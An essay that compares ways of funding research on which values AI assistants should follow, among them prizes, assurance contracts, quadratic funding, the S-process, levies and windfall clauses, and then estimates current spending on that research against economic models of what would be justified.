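Someone who wants to pay for research on behalf of neighbours or people born in 2100 still has to decide how to fund it. Most funders make grants, paying a team in advance for work it proposes to do. Grants work badly if the funder has never heard of the best person for the job, if the work needs a large team for years, or if nobody can judge an idea until others have tried to use it. They also don't help when funders are all waiting for one another to pay first. Governments, donors and economists have devised other schemes for each of these problems.

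### Paying only for success

In 1714 the British government offered a reward for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Santos and Korzekwa, in a table of historical prizes, put it at about $5.7 million in modern money. John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself to make clocks, earned the money, though many experts had expected the answer to come from astronomy. A prize suits a funder who doesn't know who can solve a problem, because anyone may enter and the funder pays nothing for failed attempts.

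The longitude prize had a clear test, which was to find longitude to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. Harrison's clock passed on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761 and 1762, but officials questioned the result, and he received the last large payment only in 1773.

An advance commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to raise the price manufacturers got for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries. Manufacturers earned the extra money only on doses that met set standards and that countries asked for.

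Both schemes need a test of success, and a question about values may not have one. If a foundation offered $5 million for the correct rule for the tenant's letter, two teams might submit opposite rules with equally good arguments. The judges would then reward whichever team agreed with them. *AI safety prizes*, a forum post, expresses doubt that anyone can specify a solution even to the technical side of alignment well enough for such a prize. It describes a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, to be paid if a diverse panel of researchers agreed that alignment was solved, but recommends smaller rewards because progress will probably come in many steps.

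In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, ran an essay contest decided by judges' opinions rather than by a test. Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* offered $25,000 in prizes, including $10,000 for the best essay. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports 90 entries. The judges then changed the prizes to match their opinions of the essays, giving $7,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $3,000 to the top four and $500 to each of ten others.

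The winning essay argued that much of wisdom is applying what past experience has already worked out, rather than reasoning afresh. One judge, the philosopher David Manley, thought wise judgements differ from unwise ones mainly in the reasoning, and advised the essay's readers to also read a rival entry that argued against making AIs "wise". Two judges warned people to read the second-placed essay critically. Rewarding a flawed essay can be sensible in philosophy, where an interesting mistake may help the next person who works on the problem, but a company couldn't treat the winning essay as an answer.

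If each entry took 40 hours, AI Impacts paid about $7 an hour for the contest's 3,600 hours of work. The rate was so low partly because 76 of the entries won nothing, and people without savings can't often work for only a chance of payment.

### What a funder can test

Much of the work that leads to a rule for the tenant's letter can be tested, even if the rule itself can't. A foundation could offer $500,000 for a collection of 2,000 real disputes between neighbours, with everyone's consent and an account from each side. An independent team could check a random sample for accuracy. People who disagree about what an assistant owes the neighbour could still agree on whether the collection was complete.

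Methods of public consultation can also be tested for reliability. Two teams could use the same method on separate samples of the public, and if they produced opposite policies, the method would be unreliable whatever one thought of the policies. Many methods might fail this test, since OpenAI's grant teams found that opinions can change from one day to the next.

Changes in a model's behaviour are the easiest to measure. A prize could go to the first team that halves the share of an assistant's letters that are unfair, tested on unseen cases, without making the assistant less useful to tenants whose complaints are fair. Somebody would first have to label letters as fair or unfair, so the test would include part of the value judgement. The funder should publish the basis for those labels before anyone enters.

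Prizes can also pay for tests. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that SafeBench, a competition for new ways of measuring AI risks, attracted nearly 100 submissions and awarded $250,000 to eight of them. The judges considered how clearly a test assessed safety, how much good would come from doing better on it, and how easily people could evaluate the results. A test of how assistants treat non-users might do a lot of good but produce results that are hard to evaluate.

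Philosophers usually test a principle by looking for counterexamples, and a prize can use the same method. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a contest for ways to get an AI to report what it really knows. It evaluated 30 proposals, awarded $70,000, and planned to publish the counterexamples along with the proposals (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). A funder could similarly offer $10,000 for a good rule for the tenant's letter, and $1,000 for each case in which the rule gives an answer that its own author can't accept. The rules would probably improve without anyone having to decide which one was correct.

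The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's money, is offering a far larger prize for something easy to verify. Manifund reports that $5 million to $20 million will go to whoever initiates independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies to look for dangers such as a model escaping from its test environment. Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and another $5 million if other funders put in twice as much. The prize was still open on November 1, 2026. The inspections concern security, but a similar prize could reward two companies for letting outsiders compare how their assistants treat people who don't use them.

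### Paying for good work afterwards

The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on whether AI systems accept correction, gives about half its money as prizes for finished work because some research is much easier to judge once it exists. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (Harms, 2026) adds that researchers don't have to apply for prizes, and that prizes sometimes buy more effort per dollar than grants. Good work can win again in later rounds.

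Manifund reports that the fund paid $27,000 in July 2026, announced another $48,000 in September, and hoped for more than $60,000 in December. Harms said in a discussion of the fund that the July money went to six researchers. Nobody can yet tell whether the prizes led to research that wouldn't have happened otherwise, because most of the winners' work probably began before they could have expected a prize.

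According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, applicants for the fund's ordinary grants asked for about $2.5 million, roughly 19 times what the fund gave out. A physician got $1,500 to study simulated cases in which an AI overrides someone's decision for their own good. A survey of what ordinary people think about corrigibility got nothing, although Harms listed it among the promising proposals that other funders should consider. Both projects are values research, since they concern how obedient an AI ought to be, and both are very cheap by the standards of AI.

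Without a test, funding decisions depend on the judge. Harms runs the fund alone and writes in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* that he had never made grants before. As precautions, he won't give money to himself, his family or his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he has set aside prize money for one of his critics. When a commenter argued that obedient AI would help a small group seize power, he replied that he might reward a good argument that the whole line of research does harm.

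Researchers also need income before a prize is awarded. Harms would like investors to provide it, through arrangements similar to impact certificates, which are tradable claims on the credit for a piece of work. For example, an investor might pay a philosopher $20,000 now in return for any later prize. If there were a one in four chance of winning $100,000, the claim would be worth $25,000 on average. But investors would need to trust that large prizes were coming, and they would favour philosophers whose conclusions the judges were likely to admire.

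Retroactive prizes are especially attractive for research on future people, because some of those people could judge it. A foundation could set aside $10 million in 2027 and let a randomly chosen group of citizens award it in 2047 to the research that had helped them most. At 5 per cent growth a year, the fund would be worth about $26.5 million by then. However, the citizens' gratitude would be weak evidence that the research had been right, because the research would have helped to shape their tastes.

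### A team with an end date

University grants suit projects that a professor and a few students can finish and publish. They are less suited to building a large dataset, which may take engineers, lawyers and fieldworkers several years and lead to few papers. A focused research organisation is a nonprofit team set up for a fixed period to produce one dataset, tool or method that neither a university nor a company would build.

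EvE Bio is a good example of a focused research organisation. Most medicines affect more parts of the body than the one they are meant for, but no company has a reason to map all these effects for its competitors' drugs. In 2023 Eric Schmidt and the investor Ken Griffin gave $50 million to Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up such organisations, to start EvE Bio and one other, or about $25 million each if the money was split evenly. EvE Bio has been testing well over a thousand approved drugs against important human receptors and publishing the results online in instalments. Anyone can already check whether the team is producing the map, though it will take years to find out whether it leads to better treatments.

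The White House's *A New Golden Age* recommends that US federal agencies fund "a new generation of mission-driven research organizations" as well as universities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it already pays some grants through Convergent, including about $2.8 million in 2026 for Atlas Computing and about $3 million for Oath Technologies.

A focused research organisation for AI values could build a much larger collection of disputes. If it started in January 2027 and had to close by December 2030, it could aim to collect 10,000 real disputes in which one person asked an AI for help against another, with both sides' accounts and a record of what happened next. People in ten countries would say what the assistant should have done, and the team would keep 1,000 of the disputes secret for testing. It might employ four fieldworkers, three social scientists, three engineers, two mediators,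 a philosopher and a lawyer. At $200,000 each, the 14 staff would cost $2.8 million a year. Participants, translation and computing would add $1.2 million a year, bringing the total to $16 million over four years.

That is about 27 times the average grant from the Alignment Project. The team might also find that few people will let a stranger record their quarrel with a neighbour, so the funder could release the first $2 million to collect 300 disputes and stop there if that proved impossible. At the end, the team would give the collection to a university archive and the secret test to a public body, then disband. It would therefore not have to keep finding questions to justify its existence, as a permanent institute does. The scheme would be a poor way to fund philosophy itself, because nobody can schedule a good argument.

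### Pledges that depend on other pledges

A donor willing to pay a tenth of that $16 million may refuse to go first, fearing that nobody will pay the rest. An assurance contract removes this fear because donors pay only if total pledges reach the target, as on many crowdfunding sites. But people may still not sign if they expect the campaign to fail, and some will hope that others reach the target without them.

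In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that the organiser of a fundraising campaign pay the people who signed up if the campaign fails. Suppose a study costs $300,000 and would be worth $50,000 to each of ten AI companies. An organiser offers them all the same contract. If all ten sign, each pays $32,000 and the study goes ahead. If any company refuses, those that signed pay nothing and receive $1,000 each from the organiser.

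| | The other nine sign | At least one of the others refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A company that signs | Gains $18,000 | Gains $1,000 |
| A company that refuses | Gains nothing | Gains nothing |

Signing is better whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, so Tabarrok called the scheme a dominant assurance contract. If all ten sign, the organiser collects $320,000 and keeps $20,000 for taking the risk. If one refuses, the organiser loses at most $9,000.

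Requiring all ten companies to sign gives each one a veto, and a company that dislikes the study may use it. The organiser could instead require only seven signatures and charge each signatory $43,000. A company that was sure seven others would sign would then prefer to stay out and read the study for free. But the campaign should still reach seven if the companies understand the offer, because any company outside could gain by joining while there are fewer than seven signatures. In 2021 Tabarrok and two other economists reported laboratory experiments in which bonuses for early pledges increased the share of projects that got funded.

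The contract helps only people who can sign it and would gain more than they pay. That excludes people born in 2100, and in practice it also excludes a million neighbours who would each gain 50 cents, because they won't read a contract for so little. It also depends on the organiser knowing roughly what the study is worth to each company. In values research, it therefore best suits work that several companies or foundations already want, such as a shared survey of what people in different countries expect from an assistant.

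Real funders use simpler versions. Tallinn contributed $10 million to Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making platform, on the condition that others contributed $10 million. Manifund reports that the platform later expected to give about $45 million in its first round, so others apparently did contribute, though some of them might have done so without the condition. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended about $9.7 million in matching pledges, which organisations receive only if they raise money elsewhere.

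### Matching many small gifts

A donor who wants to know what the public values could match other people's gifts by a formula. In 2018 Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding, in which a project receives

(Σ√cᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is the gift from person i. One adds up the square roots of all the gifts and squares the result. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project gets $10,000. The donors provide $100 of this and a matching fund provides the other $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project gets $100, with nothing from the fund.

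The formula comes from the Samuelson condition, under which spending should rise until the last dollar produces a dollar of benefit across everyone combined. When 100 people have given $1 each, another cent from any one of them adds about a dollar to the total. Each will therefore keep giving until another dollar for the project is worth only a cent to them. Across 100 people those cents add up to a dollar, so in theory the project gets the right amount even if every donor is selfish.

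The theory assumes that the matching fund never runs out and that donors ignore what it costs to fill. Real funds are limited, so they have to scale the matches down. The scheme is also easy to cheat, because splitting a gift among n fake accounts multiplies the project's total by n. A person with $100 and 100 accounts can direct $10,000. Identity checks make that harder, but they don't stop real people from colluding. A grantee could pay 100 people $50 each to donate $1, collect $10,000 and keep half of it. If 5,000 employees of an AI company each gave $1 to a study that suited their employer, the study's total under the formula would be $25 million.

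Gasquez's *Public Goods Funding* lists properties that a good scheme should have, including protection against such coalitions, a balanced budget and a reason for people to be honest about what they want. He thinks the main obstacle now is getting existing schemes used more widely. That seems right for shared software, whose users can be asked to give a dollar. It is less convincing for AI values, because most people who don't use AI don't know that they have a stake. The basic formula also ignores people who oppose a project. A foundation might still use it for a limited purpose, such as letting verified citizens choose which questions a public consultation should discuss.

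### When expert evaluators disagree

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines expert opinions through a more elaborate procedure called the S-process, short for "simulation process". The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round in which 12 evaluators advised Tallinn.

Each evaluator first estimates how much good another dollar to each applicant would do at each level of funding. An evaluator might think that the first $100,000 for a project is very valuable because it pays for a researcher, but that the next $100,000 is nearly useless. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an algorithm then goes through the evaluators in turn, allocating simulated money to whatever each one thinks would do the most good next. The evaluators vote on which topics to discuss, debate them, revise their estimates and run the simulation again. The funder also states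 how much he values deferring to each evaluator, and can adjust the grants at the end.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of taking turns. Two evaluators each have $100,000 to allocate. Their scores are how much good they expect each dollar to do.

| Possible grant | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of letters to landlords | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| First $100,000 for a safety test | 5 | 9 | 7 |
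| Second $100,000 for the safety test | 4 | 6 | 5 |

A committee that averaged the scores would spend all $200,000 on the safety test. In the S-process, the first evaluator would fund the study of letters and the second would fund the safety test. It favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*.

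This helps unusual work on values. In 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute, which had built the "moral graph" for OpenAI's grant programme, was recommended for $149,000. Evaluators who specialised in fairness recommended $116,000 of this, and those who specialised in freedom recommended $33,000. The six evaluators in the main group recommended nothing, and a simulated evaluator that used the average of everyone's scores didn't recommend anything either, so an ordinary committee might well have turned the institute down.

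However, one enthusiast can also direct money to a project that others think harmful. Manifund reports that the freedom group's evaluators recommended $31.2 million in the main 2026 round, about half the total, although the organisers had expected $2 million to $4 million. The group had also far exceeded its estimate the year before.

Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, then declined to carry out some grants that evaluators had recommended. It consulted outside organisations on disputed grants, but according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, it had wrongly told evaluators that these organisations could approve or veto them. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility and admitted that the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. In October the fund also withdrew the rest of a grant it had just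 announced, because it objected to the recipient's public statements.

The organisers measured carefully how much good each evaluator expected from a grant, and the arithmetic doesn't seem to have been at fault, but they had no settled rule for when one person's objection should stop a grant. Funders of values research should expect this problem more often than most funders, since their evaluators will disagree about which outcomes are good as well as which projects will work. They could agree before the round who may block a grant, on what grounds, and whether the applicant may reply. Public agencies may soon face the same question, because the White House recommends something similar to the S-process for American science, with reviewers able to champion very unconventional proposals.

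### Making AI companies pay

All these schemes still need a willing funder. A levy solves free riding by making every company pay. Britain used to ask gambling companies for voluntary contributions to addiction research and treatment, and some reportedly gave as little as £1. Since April 2025 they have had to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of what they win from customers. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year and assigned a fifth of it to research. A public funding body manages that share instead of the industry.

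A levy for research on AI values could be much smaller. If AI companies had combined revenue of $200 billion, a charge of 0.01 per cent would raise $20 million a year, more than the whole four-year cost of the collection of disputes. It would add a fifth of a cent to a $20 monthly subscription. The difficulties are political, since companies could move some business abroad and customers who object to the research would have to help pay for it. The body that spends the money would have to be independent of both the companies and ministers who might prefer particular answers.

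A rule that companies spend a fixed share of their own research budgets on values would be weaker, because they would choose the projects and decide what counted. A company could include work on making its assistant follow instructions, which it would have done anyway. Promises are even weaker. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very capable AI. It dissolved the team within a year, and former staff said the team had never received close to that amount. The fixed share for genome ethics lasted because it was law and applied to a public agency with a published budget.

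In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a commitment by a company to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Because most companies will never earn such profits, signing costs them little in expectation. Under one of the proposal's illustrative schedules, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed 0.1 per cent of world output, now more than $100 billion.

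Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, find that such a clause could also make a race between AI companies safer. In their model, each company can gain speed by taking less care. The less it would mind a competitor's victory, the more care it takes. The leading company chooses a level of safety equal to

lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. Safety is the chance of avoiding disaster, and enmity measures how bad a company considers a competitor's victory, on a scale where a disaster is 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the chance of avoiding disaster is only 25 per cent.

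If every company agrees to give away half its winnings, and values each donated dollar at 80 cents, losing becomes less bad because half the prize goes to causes the loser also supports. In the model, effective enmity falls to about 0.44 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 45 per cent. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41, even after the donation, and a loser's rises from 0.05 to about 0.23. Bova and colleagues suggest an assurance contract, under which the agreement takes effect only if every competitor signs.

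The result depends on whether companies can trust one another's promises. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings. By the time a company earned such profits, it would also have built its AI and chosen the AI's values, so the money would arrive too late for research to inform those choices. It could pay for later research or compensate people those choices had harmed. A clause that included a small payment on signing would be more useful to someone studying what to put in next year's model specification.

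Sharing AI wealth sooner has attracted some political interest. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes a proposal, supported by President Trump and OpenAI, for AI companies to donate shares to a public fund. Industry sources estimated the stake at 1 to 5 per cent, and the government would probably need authorisation from Congress to hold it. OpenAI has suggested that the fund could pay money directly to citizens. Such payments would reach many people who don't use AI, but would not change the assistants themselves. If the fund set aside one-hundredth of a 3 per cent stake in a company worth $1 trillion, it would have $300 million for research. But the proposal is voluntary, so each company still has a reason to leave donating to the others.

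A funder could combine several of the schemes. For example, a levy could pay for the collection of disputes, and prizes could then reward whoever used it to make assistants fairer.

| Scheme | Values research it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prize or advance commitment | Measured changes in how a model treats non-users | Somebody has to agree on the test first |
| Retroactive prize | Philosophical arguments, criticism and early work on future people | Researchers wait for their money, and the judge's taste decides |
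| Focused research organisation | Large datasets, such as disputes told from both sides | The team can't easily change course if it chose the wrong product |
| Assurance contract | Surveys and tests that several companies or foundations want | Neighbours and future people can't sign |
| Quadratic funding | Choosing questions for public consultations | Fake donors, collusion and the absence of most non-users |
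| S-process | Unusual projects with one strong supporter | It needs clear rules for handling objections |
| Levy | Continuing research on non-users and society as a whole | It takes a law, and an independent body to spend the money |
| Windfall clause | Later research and revisions, after AI has made someone very rich | The money may come after the most important choices |

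## How much money reaches values research

Nobody publishes a total for spending on values research. The nearest figures cover AI safety as a whole, and they vary with the definition. Coefficient's public database lists $324.3 million in 2025 grants from its main AI fund, or $409.3 million including its fund for other catastrophic-risk opportunities. Coefficient also said it committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and building the field. Manifund saw the second fund's 2025 total fall from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

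### Why the totals disagree

Companies disclose even less about their spending. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds from one AI company's accounts that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing was for purposes other than serving paying customers. The accounts don't show how much of that was for safety research, so Gan assumes in the model that safety gets 5 per cent of all computing power. Even people inside the company would find it hard to separate safety spending from the rest, because safety research can also make a model more capable. Spending on values research is even harder to identify, because it goes mainly to salaries and little of it to computing.

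Funders often announce money long before they pay it. Manifund cites a September 2026 report that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, approved agreements for more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation's total would be about four times as large if it were based on announcements instead of payments.

Several totals can also include the same dollar. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), from a nonprofit that does technical safety research, lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to those funders' own totals would count much of it twice. Some of the money was also conditional. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in 2025, but $719,000 of this was a pledge to add 25 cents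 to each dollar from other donors, so FAR.AI had to raise about $2.9 million from them to collect the full pledge.

### What thirteen funders give

The best starting point is Manifund's digest of November 1, 2026, whose entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. Funding has grown quickly: when Stephen McAleese compiled an earlier overview in 2023, yearly giving was much closer to $100 million than to $500 million.

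The 2026 total is much less reliable than the 2025 total because it consists largely of plans. The last column of this table replaces the six least reliable entries with amounts that funders have listed or announced, or with what they gave the year before.

| Funder | Listed for 2026 | Basis of the listed figure | Cautious figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | A plan for catastrophic risks in general | $527 million |
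| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | An estimate from grants it was finalising in June | $130 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | A target on a hiring page it has since removed | $60 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | An upper limit that also covers other causes | $30 million |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Money it planned to mobilise by December | $60 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | Private messages to Manifund | $25 million |
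| Seven smaller funders | $162 million | Published totals and estimates | $162 million |
| Total | $1,852 million | | $994 million |

The cautious figure for Coefficient is the $287 million in its database plus three large grants that Manifund found were missing from it. One of those grants covers two years, and Coefficient may announce more before the end of December, so the true total for 2026 is probably between the two columns.

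Double counting affects the totals much less than these guesses do. For example, Coefficient pays for part of the $11 million that the training organisation BlueDot Impact expects to give, and some funders make grants through others on the list. The overlaps that Manifund identifies add up to at most about $16 million, less than 1 per cent of the higher total.

### Separating out the values share

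Nearly all this money goes to other subjects, such as interpretability, security and policy. Identifying the part that goes to values research requires written rules, which should be set before anyone looks at the grants. Ideally, two people would apply the rules separately and compare their answers.

A narrow definition could include only organisations whose main work is helping people decide which values an AI should have, or designing ways for the public to take part in that decision. A broad definition could add organisations for which this is a substantial part of their work, and count their grants in full. Both should exclude money that a recipient grants to others if those grants are counted separately. Both should also exclude work on making a model follow instructions, even if it is described as "alignment".

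The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is a good sample because the fund publishes every amount. It recommended $34.33 million in total, and ten of the recipients fit one of the two definitions.

| Recipient | Relevant work | Grant | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Democratic ways of governing AI | $195,000 | Narrow |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | Collecting people's values for AI to follow | $149,000 | Narrow |
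| EthicsNet Creed.Space | Ways to state values for an AI | $80,000 | Narrow |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Conflict between AI systems, and severe suffering | $200,000 | Broad |
| Angelina Wang's lab at Cornell | Fairness and responsible AI | $170,000 | Broad |
| Rethink Priorities' worldview team | Whose welfare counts, and how much | $166,000 | Broad |
| Forethought | AI character, among other subjects | $103,000 | Broad |
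| Plurality Institute | Cooperation among people who disagree | $100,000 | Broad |
| Compassion in Machine Learning | Making models care about animals and other beings | $83,000 | Broad |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Humanity's long-term choices | $60,000 | Broad |

The three narrow grants total $424,000, or 1.2 per cent of the round, and all ten total about $1.3 million, or 3.8 per cent. Roughly $5 million of the round went to subjects outside AI, such as pandemic prevention. Excluding that money would raise the shares only to about 1.4 and 4.4 per cent.

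Several of these decisions are debatable. Compassion in Machine Learning starts from a view about what models should care about and studies how to instil it, so under a stricter definition its work would count as engineering or advocacy. Two larger recipients, ACS Research and PIBBSS, could be added because they draw on several disciplines to study how AI systems and societies behave. Together they received recommendations of $1.72 million, and including them would raise the broad share to 8.8 per cent. The grant descriptions don't settle these cases, because they always give the purpose as "general support". This method would also miss the work of a philosopher employed at a large policy institute.

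All the support for the three narrow grants came from the fairness and freedom specialists, as it did for the Meaning Alignment Institute. The main group of evaluators recommended nearly $15 million in total but nothing for these three organisations, so the narrow share would probably have been zero without the specialists.

That makes the round a poor guide to funders without such specialists. Coefficient's published grants would be a much better sample, but its fund totals don't show what each recipient does. Until someone classifies those grants individually, the best available figure for the whole field comes from a scenario. If all 13 funders had devoted the same shares to values research in 2025, they would have spent between $7 million and $22 million on it. If Coefficient spent nothing on it, the other funders would have spent only $2 million to $6 million. The humanities foundations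 and public programmes outside Manifund's list might add $10 million to $20 million a year under the broad definition.

Estimates of funding for values research in 2026 range from about $12 million (the narrow share of the cautious total) to about $70 million (the broad share of the higher total). The upper figure depends on funders carrying out all their plans and on values research keeping its share as the field grows. The second condition is doubtful because the largest new programmes concentrate on catastrophic risks.

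### Estimating what companies spend

Public information, such as authors' names and job titles, gives some indication of a company's effort. OpenAI's Model Spec has dozens of contributors. If there were 40 and each gave a tenth of their time, their work would amount to four full-time jobs. Counting the two people who worked on public input in 2024 as full-time would bring the total to six.

| Company | Public evidence | Low guess, full-time jobs | High guess, full-time jobs |
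|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Contributors to the Model Spec, and a small team for public input | 6 | 20 |
| Anthropic | Two philosophers who wrote much of the constitution, and a team that studies Claude's persona | 5 | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | Authors of its two projects on fair principles and group agreement | 5 | 20 |
| All other developers | Occasional papers and tests | 4 | 15 |
| Total | | 20 | 80 |

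If each job costs between $500,000 and $1.5 million a year, including pay, surveys and computing, the total is between $10 million and $120 million a year. The high estimate includes people who train a model's character as well as those who decide what it should be, and the low estimate may miss researchers who never publish. The range is wide, but reaching a billion dollars would require very different assumptions.

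Companies may therefore spend more on values research than donors do. This fits the earlier finding that a company needs a rule for every request its assistant receives, but we can infer little from it about how much of the research concerns neighbours or future people.

Either way, the sums are tiny next to the companies' other spending. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about $19.5 billion. The 2026 estimates for donors and companies combined come to between 0.1 and 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development budget. If AI companies had combined revenue of $200 billion, as in the levy example, the high guess for their spending on values research would be 0.06 per cent of that revenue.

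Values research also receives much less money than technical safety. In the 2025 scenario, its funding is between 2 and 6 per cent of what Coefficient alone committed to technical safety, security and building up the field.

### How much would be enough?

A small share of a large budget may still be enough. Gan notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For Anthropic, that would be about $6.5 billion a year. But the proposal combines safety and ethics in one target, so a company could meet it without funding any research on values.

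The most careful attempt to derive a figure is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). He starts from the value American agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per head in a year.

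His model has a typical person with income y, who divides it between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk of extinction. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of life afterwards and β discounts the future. Spending should rise until

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

The left side is the person's loss from consuming one dollar less, and the right side is the gain from using that dollar to make survival more likely. Like the Samuelson condition, this compares the loss from spending one more dollar with the benefit.

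In the main case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years. He assumes that spending could in principle remove half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. If people place no value on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If they care about a future population as large as today's, the best share rises to 29.5 per cent.

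Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the simulations, but zero in a third of them.

The zeros come from a simple condition. Spending anything is a mistake if

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, T is the number of years available and W is what people would pay to remove that part of the risk, measured in years of output. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would fall from 15.8 per cent of output to nothing.

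One per cent of American output is roughly $290 billion a year. According to a press comparison in DT Next, actual spending was 0.03 per cent of what Jones thought justifiable. Even Manifund's higher total for 2026 is about 0.6 per cent of that $290 billion.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They compare a future with risky AI with one in which AI is certain to bring abundance but people give up part of their consumption every year for ever. Even if the risk is as low as the most optimistic experts think, people should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent. Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment in safety "colossal". But their figure is what people should give up to remove the risk completely, which no one can offer them. Jones's model is more useful for setting a budget because it includes the effect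 of each extra dollar, although he had to assume the size of that effect.

### Why Jones's figure is not a budget for values research

The model covers only extinction. It omits other harms, such as a person losing their home over an unfair letter or a society surviving but losing its freedom, so Jones's figure could be too low for values research.

It could also be far too high. His figure covers everything that might reduce the risk, including security, monitoring and vaccines, and doesn't divide the money among them. Some values research has nothing to do with extinction. His model also has one typical person, so everybody in it agrees about what is worth protecting, but disagreement is the main difficulty in choosing values for AI.

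The financial case for values research depends heavily on how much the research lowers the chance of extinction. Using Jones's value of $10 million per life and a US population of about 340 million, lowering that chance by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion. A $100 million programme that achieved this would be an excellent investment. If it lowered the chance by one in a billion, the benefit would be $3.4 million and the programme would be a waste on this measure. It would break even at about one in 34 million. Nobody can measure the effect of a philosophy grant that precisely, or even be sure that it is positive.

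A more practical approach is to add up the costs of individual projects. The collection of disputes proposed earlier would cost $4 million a year. If one in ten of the teams that OpenAI turned down for its democratic grants deserved the same $100,000, they would need about $10 million. Repeated surveys in many countries, independent tests of how assistants treat non-users and a few dozen philosophers might cost another $20 million to $40 million. These guesses, each open to challenge, suggest that the field could use roughly $35 million to $55 million a year on top of what it has. That would at least double the narrow estimate for donors in 2026, but it is thousands of times smaller than Jones's 1 per cent.

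### Whether money is the bottleneck

The opposing view is that the field lacks people, good questions or access to companies, and that more money would mostly raise salaries. Coefficient's search for founders through Project Tailwind is some evidence for this, since a funder with plenty of good applicants would have less reason to search.

People who can judge proposals also seem scarce. Coefficient has about 75 people working on AI for a planned $1 billion, or one for every $13 million. Manifund lists one full-time employee at the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which expects to give $40 million. It lists three named staff at the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme for an estimated $250 million. Overstretched staff will tend to prefer a few large grants to organisations they already know. Most values projects are small and unfamiliar, so they could go unfunded even while funders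 struggle to spend their money.

Some small-grant programmes have found more projects they consider worth funding than they have money for, though reviewers can be too generous. In 2026, a new programme, grantmaking.ai, gave $1 million to 33 safety projects out of 581 applicants. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 projects they considered worth funding received nothing. The average grant was about $30,000, so covering those 58 at the same rate would have taken less than $2 million more. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) published recommendations beyond what Jaan Tallinn was paying for, in the hope that other donors would fund them.

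Funders can also pay to train more people, though this takes time. BlueDot has paid 95 people an average of about $59,000 to move into AI safety or biosecurity. FAR.AI planned to use its new funding to double its technical team from 15 researchers and to train more than 20 fellows a year. This may be easier in values research than in technical safety, because universities already train many more philosophers and social scientists than they employ. Those people usually lack experience with how companies build models.

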